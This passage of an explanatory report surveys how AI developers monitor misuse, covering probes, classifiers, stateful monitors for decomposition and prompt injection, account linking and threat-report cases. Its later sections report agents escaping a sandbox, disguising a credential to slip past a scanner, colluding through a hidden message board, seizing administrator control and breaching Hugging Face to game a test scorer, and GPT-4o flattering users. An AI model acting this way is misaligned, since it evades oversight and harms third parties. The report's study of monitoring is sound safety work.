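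They fixed this by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. The new probe missed only 3% of those attacks, even though they had trained it only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

Google's team also tested a two-stage system, with a different rule for passing requests on. The system allows a request if the probe's score is very low, flags it immediately if the score is very high, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in the uncertain range between. One combination of probe and language model had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, on a measure that counts some errors more heavily than others, and cost about one-fiftieth as much. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

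The rates for each method on its own show how much the result depends on the kind of request.

| Kind of prompt | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
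| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that turn harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that another model has disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe matches a full language model on direct requests but does much worse on disguised ones. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Their work still informed probes that Google has put into public versions of Gemini. The team tested probes only on what users type, not on Gemini's answers.

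### Why most flags are wrong

Three measures describe how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how rare harm is.

As an illustration, a service might handle 1 billion exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be a good result by the standards of the table above, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges. It also flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1 million. That is about 11,000 wrong flags for each correct one, a precision of 0.009% (90 divided by 1,000,090).

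A second check with the same rates could remove most of the false flags, provided its mistakes were independent of the first check's.

| Checks | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | about 1 million | 0.009% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 81 | about 1,000 | about 7.5% |
| Two, where the second repeats one in ten of the first's false flags | 81 to 90 | about 100,000 | below 0.1% |

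The last row is probably closer to real systems, because independence rarely holds. If the word "toxin" misleads one classifier, it may well mislead another that learned from similar examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less strongly with those of a separate classifier than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. This is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier, but the two still fall well short of the independence the middle row assumes.

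Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an exchange is flagged. If a system refused 0.05% of a billion exchanges a day, it would refuse 500,000, nearly all from innocent people. Many of them would lose only a minute or get an answer from a weaker model. But if staff had to read a million flagged exchanges a day, at two minutes each, the work would take more than 4,000 people eight hours a day, and nearly everything they read would be innocent. Companies therefore need more evidence before they involve human reviewers or accuse anyone. Other requests from the same account can supply some of it, and may also reveal a harmful task that someone has split into harmless-looking requests.

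The same arithmetic applies to the ratings that Claude gives its own conversations. According to Business Today, Anthropic reports that on Fable 5 these ratings identify 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a billion harmless conversations would produce 10 million flags, so the ratings are better suited to sorting conversations for later study than to blocking them. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier rather than recall in the strict sense, so it doesn't account for attacks that both miss.

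Anthropic's 2026 review of contractor chats that ran without bioweapon filters shows how rare clear misuse can be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to search those chats for harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and nearly all the others came from exercises in which contractors deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the 62 that remained unexplained and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful had possible harmful uses. The search flagged few enough chats to make human reading manageable, but its recall is unknown, so nobody can say how much it missed.

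### Researchers whose work looks dangerous

A classifier will hardly ever wrongly flag the driver who asks her insurer about a windscreen, but it may often wrongly flag people who work with viruses or computer security. Google's probe wrongly flags 6.7% of a set of harmless questions that Google chose because they resemble attacks. A security analyst who asked 20 such questions a day would get at least one false flag on three days out of four, if the errors were independent. An analyst's usual mix of work would be flagged less often.

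When Kramár and colleagues at Google set the probe's threshold, they gave errors on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and wrongly flagged security questions a weight of 2. They openly accept an occasional flag on a harmless security question. This protects the great majority of users from false flags, but it wrongly flags security specialists more often.

Classifiers also block some legitimate researchers by design. Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research tasks, as well as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems and find the weak points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", so blocking a vaccine researcher's work doesn't count as a false positive if the work falls under the policy. The published false positive rate can therefore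 be low even when a lot of legitimate work is blocked.

Fable 5's safeguards were especially strict when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the copying of Claude's abilities into other models, and the building of advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is consistent with the 0.05% from the earlier trial, because a session can contain many exchanges and the trial covered fewer subjects, but the session figure gives a better idea of how often users noticed. Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that sent users to the weaker model as "sometimes comically" broad.

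Anthropic has since loosened the classifiers several times. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that switches to a weaker model over biology had fallen by about 85% in the company's tests. The change was mainly meant to help people with questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. In early testing in November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. These figures omit the starting rates, so a biologist cannot tell from them how often Fable 5.2 will block her requests.

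Progress on reducing false positives has not been steady, because a missed attack is more dangerous when the model is more capable. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works on false positives.

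Narrower rules can help more than a new threshold. Opus 5 is allowed to look for weaknesses in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often search. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the rate at which classifiers triggered on a coding benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with that model. He adds that the rule favours companies that release only compiled programs, because outside researchers cannot use Opus 5 to check that software without an exemption.

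Exemptions are the main remedy for professionals whose work is blocked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can remove blocks for people who hunt for bugs or research security weaknesses, and businesses can apply to use Claude for penetration testing. A similar programme covers the life sciences. Organisations that pass can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. OpenAI reserves the strongest cyber tools of GPT-6 Astra for selected users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

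Verification makes sense because it provides some evidence of who is asking and why, which the text of a request cannot. It suits large organisations better than students or independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them. Someone with a stolen password can also get around it.

People must also apply for an exemption before they need it. From the reports he had seen, thezvi understood that Hugging Face tried to respond to the July attack with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and he blames the company for not seeking an exemption. That is partly fair, since Hugging Face is a large technical company, but a hospital or a small firm may not learn that it needs one until an attack is under way.

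## Finding misuse spread over many requests and accounts

Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework assistant that may explain anything but must not write their essays. Over about an hour, one pupil asks it for an example of a strong opening sentence about the French Revolution, the main causes of the revolution, a short paragraph on bread prices, a phrase that links two paragraphs, and a closing thought. Together the answers give him his essay, but a classifier that checks each exchange separately has nothing to flag, because each request is allowed on its own.

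Researchers call it decomposition when someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. A more accurate classifier would not help much, because another pupil may ask about bread prices in exactly the same words while revising for a test. The two pupils differ in what else they asked and what they did with the answers. A company rarely learns what people do with answers, so it has to compare requests with one another, which requires a record of earlier requests. This need is Anthropic's main argument for its 30-day rule.

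### How a monitor with memory works

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for related requests across all of a service's accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another program converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then adds the request to the group whose average embedding is closest, or starts a new group if none is close enough.

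The system then calculates a running score for the group by adding up its highest suspicion scores:

*S* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the *k* highest scores. If *S* passes a threshold and enough of the earlier requests were individually suspicious, a language model reads the collected transcripts and decides whether to refuse the latest request. The system also calls this model when a single request scores high, but not high enough to be refused outright.

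In the school example, the assistant might block any single request that scores 0.8 or more. The pupil's five requests score 0.45 each, so all of them get through. If *k* is 5 and the threshold for the group is 2, the total is 1.8 after four requests and 2.25 after the fifth, which triggers the closer check. The method counts only the highest scores because a popular subject attracts thousands of innocent requests, whose tiny scores would eventually add up to more than any threshold.

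Brown and colleagues tested the system on computer security contest problems, which they split up and hid among records of ordinary work by AI agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught up to 87.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 3%, while a monitor without memory caught 75% at a false positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the share of attacks caught fell to 65.8% with memory and 55% without, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the system seldom called the language model.

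Memory clearly helped in these tests, but the paper reports that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a real service has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each attack. Memory can also cause false positives. An early version of the monitor kept ambiguous examples for too long, which made later requests in the same group look worse than they were. Six testers spent two months attacking the monitor, and their work led the researchers to fix this. The testing also unexpectedly showed that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, since attackers tend to try variations of the same jailbreak from several accounts.

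### Whether monitors flag the right moment

A monitor that can stop an agent also has to act early enough to prevent harm, such as the agent sending out stolen data, but not so early that it interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured this in October with about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Others contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider plants in material the agent reads, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. The researchers marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to a harmful act until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message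 68. A first flag between those points counts as timely, while one at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

The paper compares 17 monitor configurations. Some judged what the requests in a conversation seemed to be aiming at, and others judged what the agent was doing. The measure used is AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. The table shows four of the configurations, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model.

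| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, decomposition | Harmful decompositions flagged at any time | First flag inside the harm window, decomposition | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest message only; judges the action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| The whole conversation; judges content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The whole conversation; judges the action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
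| Quotations that another model picks out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

The monitor that judged content did no better than chance on prompt injection, largely because of how the researchers built the test. The harmless transcripts also contain planted instructions, but the agent ignores them. A monitor that reacts to the planted text therefore gives harmful and harmless transcripts similar scores. It could still detect an attempted attack, but not whether the attack had worked.

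All the monitors were poor at locating the harm in decomposition. Even the best put its first flag inside the window only half the time, and almost all the errors were early flags. The researchers read 21 of these early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag may usefully warn an investigator who reads the transcript the next day, but an automatic block at the same point might stop innocent work. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. With thresholds chosen on separate transcripts, the Gemma monitors' figures for decomposition fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

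When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A team looking for people who misuse models might disagree, since the user did ask for something harmful.

The results come from artificial conversations. One Gemma model wrote the agents' side and invented the output of every tool, and AI models also marked where the harm began. When a different model repeated the marking on 40 transcripts, it chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The main test also doesn't show how well the monitors would work against someone trying to evade them. The paper cautions against treating the high AUC scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

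### What a large service could afford

Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A company that supervises a few hundred of its own agents could review that many false flags, but a large public service could not. If a service ran 10 million harmless agent sessions a day, a 10% rate would produce a million false flags. A hundred reviewers, each spending ten minutes per transcript, could read 4,800 in an eight-hour day. To stay within their capacity, the service would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%. Even then, nearly all the transcripts they read would be harmless, for the base-rate reasons given earlier.

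A further automated check could reduce the number of flagged cases before anyone read them. But a recall of 94% at a 10% false positive rate is a poor guide to recall at 0.05%, where the monitor can flag only the most blatant cases. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set tighter limits on false positives, 1% for harmless requests that resemble parts of an attack and 0.5% for other harmless traffic. They conclude that effective monitoring under these limits depends on reliable evidence of which requests belong together.

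### Linking accounts

In Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, each harmful task takes place in a single conversation. A real operator may use hundreds of accounts, so a company has to work out which of them belong together. It can look for accounts that share a payment card or a network address, or that are used on devices with the same unusual combination of settings. It can also compare behaviour, such as when accounts are active and how their prompts are worded.

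Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one group of accounts with shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. In another group, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at an AI company. Anthropic says that in some cases other firms confirmed its conclusions after seeing the same operators on their own platforms.

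Combining such signals can produce false confidence. Suppose the odds that two random accounts belong to the same operator are one in a million. A shared payment card might multiply those odds by 1,000, a shared network address by 100 and matching hours of activity by 10. Together, these signals multiply the odds by a million, so even with all three, the accounts are only about as likely as not to belong to the same operator.

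Even this calculation assumes that the signals are independent, and for innocent people they often aren't. Two colleagues at a small firm share a payment card, an office network and working hours because they work together. If both use a program that writes prompts for them, their wording will match as well. A company that treats these as four separate pieces of evidence may wrongly conclude that it has found a coordinated group.

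Tracing accounts through shared networks can also bring in people who have no connection to the person under investigation. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), investigators traced one account's logins to machines that a group of banned accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The customers may all have broken Anthropic's rules by buying access this way, but one customer's research is not evidence of the others' purposes.

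A stolen access key can also make a legitimate business look guilty. In another case in the report, attackers used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anything Anthropic recorded under that key would at first have looked like the company's own activity.

Some of the people whose words appeared in these investigations had not chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. The September report describes several of those customers' projects, including an engineer's internal system that contained working passwords. Anthropic's investigators evidently examined these exchanges closely enough to describe them, although the engineer believed he was using a different company's model.

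### Identity checks and vetted access

Proof of identity makes linking accounts more reliable, because a banned user will find a second identity harder to get than a second email address. Anthropic can require it when its systems detect signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country the company doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In February 2026 the company also reported stricter checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which it said were the types people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

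These checks make misuse harder but don't end it. One operator that Anthropic banned in May 2026 regained access within days. The checks also burden honest users, some of whom have no suitable documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that users lose some access and privacy when stronger proof of identity is required.

Vetted access goes further, since the company asks what work a person does and where, as well as who they are. Anthropic bases its case for it partly on five investigations into biological research. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that could make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and found that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. In two others, into research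 on toxins, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably tell good intentions from bad in such work, and that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. The cases give less support to Anthropic's claim that it needs to retain data, since a vetted institution could keep its own records and produce them on request.

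An institution's name is also a crude signal of misuse. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions from what it calls adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its investigators therefore saw far more legitimate research than suspicious work.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

Developers publish some of what their investigators find. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and shared some of the results in Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Anthropic's own threat reports describe a few cases in more detail. The company chooses these cases because they are notable rather than typical, so readers cannot tell from them what share of misuse the company catches.

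The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025), the company first detected suspicious activity in mid-September. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the tool automated 80–90% of the work of breaking in, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

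This was decomposition on a large scale. As Brown and colleagues summarise the case, a program outside Claude divided the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security work. Anthropic discovered the full operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, and then disrupted it. By then, the attackers had already gained access to confirmed high-value targets, including major technology companies, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*.

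Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic's investigators had the session records, and the victims knew what had happened on their own systems, but Anthropic did not name the victims. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) relies on the company's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

A later case had somewhat better support. In September 2026 Anthropic described a group that it believed was working for Russian intelligence and had targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Microsoft had already reported in July on one of the methods the group used, which gave readers a second source for part of Anthropic's account, though not for what the group had done with Claude.

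### A network of dating apps

Sometimes even a careful reader of the conversation would miss the harm. The September report describes a studio in China that used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companionship app. No single exchange showed that the person on the other side had been deceived or that the studio was charging for messages.

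Investigators could recognise the fraud only by combining the conversations with facts about the business, such as its advertising and the real people it employed to make video calls. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to Apple, Google and other AI companies, but gave the identities of the apps' publishers only to Apple and Google. It also published the web addresses and names of the apps. Outside researchers can use these to check that the apps existed, but not to check how many personas Claude played.

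### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic objected that these three had done it without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

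Anthropic's post includes a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might send something similar. The prompt became evidence of misuse only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

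Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic wrote to two US senators on 10 June about a later, larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In the letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, it had counted over 151 million exchanges for May to July.

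These totals are hard to compare because the periods overlap. If the whole increase came after 5 June, the operators averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from then until the end of July. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But some of the increase may be earlier exchanges that the company connected to Alibaba only later. An outsider cannot tell which, and the difference matters because in the second case the June figure left out exchanges that the company had missed at the time.

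Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the operators quickly moved to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so here too a shared network did not mean a single customer. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them as a group. It has also built classifiers to detect this kind of copying, and Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training another model. According to Music Business Worldwide, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about such attempts.

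The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the claims, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-affiliated newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic later also accused in its September report. Tian called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, so the central factual question is whether these companies used thousands of false accounts to do it.

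Anthropic has its own interests here, since these companies are its competitors and its February post uses the cases to argue for US controls on exports of advanced chips. That doesn't make the evidence false, and investigators ordinarily rely on the kinds of connections it describes. But the payment records, network addresses and prompts that would settle the matter remain with Anthropic and the unnamed firms that it says confirmed some of its findings.

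## Watching what models and agents do

A driver who asks her insurer's assistant an honest question can still be harmed if a new version of the model gives worse answers, or if an agent does something nobody asked for. To catch these problems, the company has to watch the model instead of the user. The company can study the model's answers, an agent's actions and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

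### What an agent's log contains

If the insurer lets its assistant open claims and approve small payments, its engineers can record which version of the model was running, whether it refused a request and whether a tool returned an error. For each action, they can also record the tool the agent called, the details it sent, the permission it used and any outside address it contacted. Some of these entries are easy to interpret. An agent that handles windscreen claims does not need the payroll system, so even one attempt to open it is worth investigating.

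Software can also check an agent's actions against written rules before they take effect. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built such a monitor for four principles of EU data-protection law. The monitor turns an agent's work into a numbered list of events, such as messages, tool calls and recorded consents, and labels each with the personal data involved and the purpose.

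In one example, a shop's agent may send marketing emails only to customers who have agreed to receive them. A customer claims she consented yesterday, and the agent tries to send the email. The monitor looks for an earlier consent event, which only the shop's opt-in system can create. It finds none and blocks the email. In other cases, the monitor can allow an action unchanged or after removing data that the task does not require. It keeps one record of the actions it allowed and another, for auditors, of everything the agent attempted.

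The rules are exact, but the labels are less reliable because another program has to work out from ordinary language what data a message contains. With perfect labels, none of the test attacks succeeded. When the researchers introduced a 10% error rate, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the false positive rate reached 16%. Few businesses could accept interrupting one honest customer in six. The monitor also catches only violations that someone has written a rule for.

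### A baseline and an alert

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a model behaves. Often the only sign is a change in a rate, so engineers first need to know the normal rate, called the baseline.

Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and normally refuses 2% of them. The daily figure will vary by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

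*SE* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.14 percentage points

Here *p* is the baseline rate and *n* is the number of questions. A common rule is to raise an alert when the rate is more than three standard errors above the baseline, or above about 2.4% in this case. If a new version of the model refuses 2.6% of questions, the 60 extra refusals trigger the alert on the first day. A smaller insurer with 500 questions a day would need about ten days of data to detect the same change.

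With this rule, chance alone sets off a false alert for any one measure about once every two years. But a company tracking 200 unrelated measures would get a false alert about every four days.

An alert also does not identify the cause of a change. After a hailstorm, drivers may ask unusual questions, and refusals may rise even though the model is the same. Engineers can rule out a shift in users' questions by asking the old and new versions the same set of questions, or by giving each version to a random group of users over the same period.

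### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both kinds of comparison can miss a fault that nobody has thought to measure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive decisions.

OpenAI later said that the update had done well in its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it before its full release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. It had no release test for flattery. Over the following weekend, users posted examples and complained. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

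Counts of errors or refusals would not have revealed this fault, because the model was answering normally. A monitor that counted thumbs-up clicks could even have recorded the flattery as an improvement. OpenAI had made more use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the update, and it acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

### Reading only the model's answers

A company may be able to measure unhealthy behaviour in conversation without reading what users write. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a November paper from Microsoft, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads only the model's responses. It looks for eight behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm. Four are claims by the model to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. The others are encouraging the user's attachment, offering itself as a replacement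 for human relationships, promising to agree whatever the evidence, and helping to invade someone's privacy.

The system, like Anthropic's two-stage one, passes only suspicious responses to a language model. On responses that a person had labelled, it averaged 86% precision and 76% recall across the eight behaviours. However, most of the training and test material was artificial, and only one person supplied the labels.

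The researchers then tried the system on real conversations. It flagged 1.5% of about 10,000 responses in a broad collection of chats, and 14.9% of 6,237 responses in conversations from a study of delusions. Flags also came in clusters, and after a response that encouraged attachment, the next response was about seven times as likely as average to do the same. A company could use the 1.5% rate as a baseline and investigate if a new version raised it. It could also look for conversations in which flags accumulate.

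The monitor cannot establish that anyone was harmed, because the same affectionate reply might deepen one person's isolation and merely amuse another, depending on their circumstances. Akpinar and colleagues therefore warn against using flags to judge individual users. A monitor given only the reply "Yes, you're right" also cannot distinguish a model confirming a sum from one confirming a delusion. Much of GPT-4o's flattery would probably have fallen outside the eight behaviours, since the closest is an explicit promise of unconditional agreement.

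Fiction may cause false flags. In chats with Replika, a companion app, the language model used alone flagged 26.7% of responses as claims to have a body. Most of the flagged responses contained role-play stage directions, so they may not have been literal claims. The researchers also could not measure recall on the real conversations, because nobody had labelled them all.

Leaving out users' messages only partly protects their privacy. A reply about managing diabetes while going through a divorce reveals a lot about the person who asked.

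### Judging a sequence of actions

Harm from an agent may depend on how its actions combine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computer meant to limit what it could reach, and published its work. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method.

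In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to look for other systems' private answers. The model disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and gave this reason in both its chain of thought and its comments to the user. A monitor that checks each action separately could approve every step of such an attempt.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, like the better monitors in Pramod and colleagues' tests. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can check the work and let it continue. But a user who wants the job finished has a reason to dismiss the alert.

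OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier cases. It says that its new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that all those they missed were of low severity, but it gives no figures. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to enter computers belonging to other employees, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The outcomes were minor partly by luck, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous the next missed action might be.

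### How OpenAI detected the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the day it discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages on an internal service that supplied software packages, and from there they reached the internet.

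METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

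| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training, then reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents, but they let the test continue. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July, nine days after it happened |
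| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI uncovered this about 11 days later, after an alert on 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert the same day led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

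Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe.

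The failure was partly a gap in coverage. OpenAI already used monitors that read chains of thought on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. People also failed to act on what they saw. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

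OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour. The replay also cannot show what staff would have done with the alert. OpenAI has since dealt more directly with the mistake of 27 June by telling responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that those alerts are false.

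A live incident in September provides better evidence. A model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet. According to Business Today, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. Detection had improved from days to minutes, but the alert still came after the model had reached the internet.

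### Who checked the account, and whether agents altered the logs

METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts but had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The evidence for the delays in OpenAI's detection therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself, although its account reflects poorly on the company.

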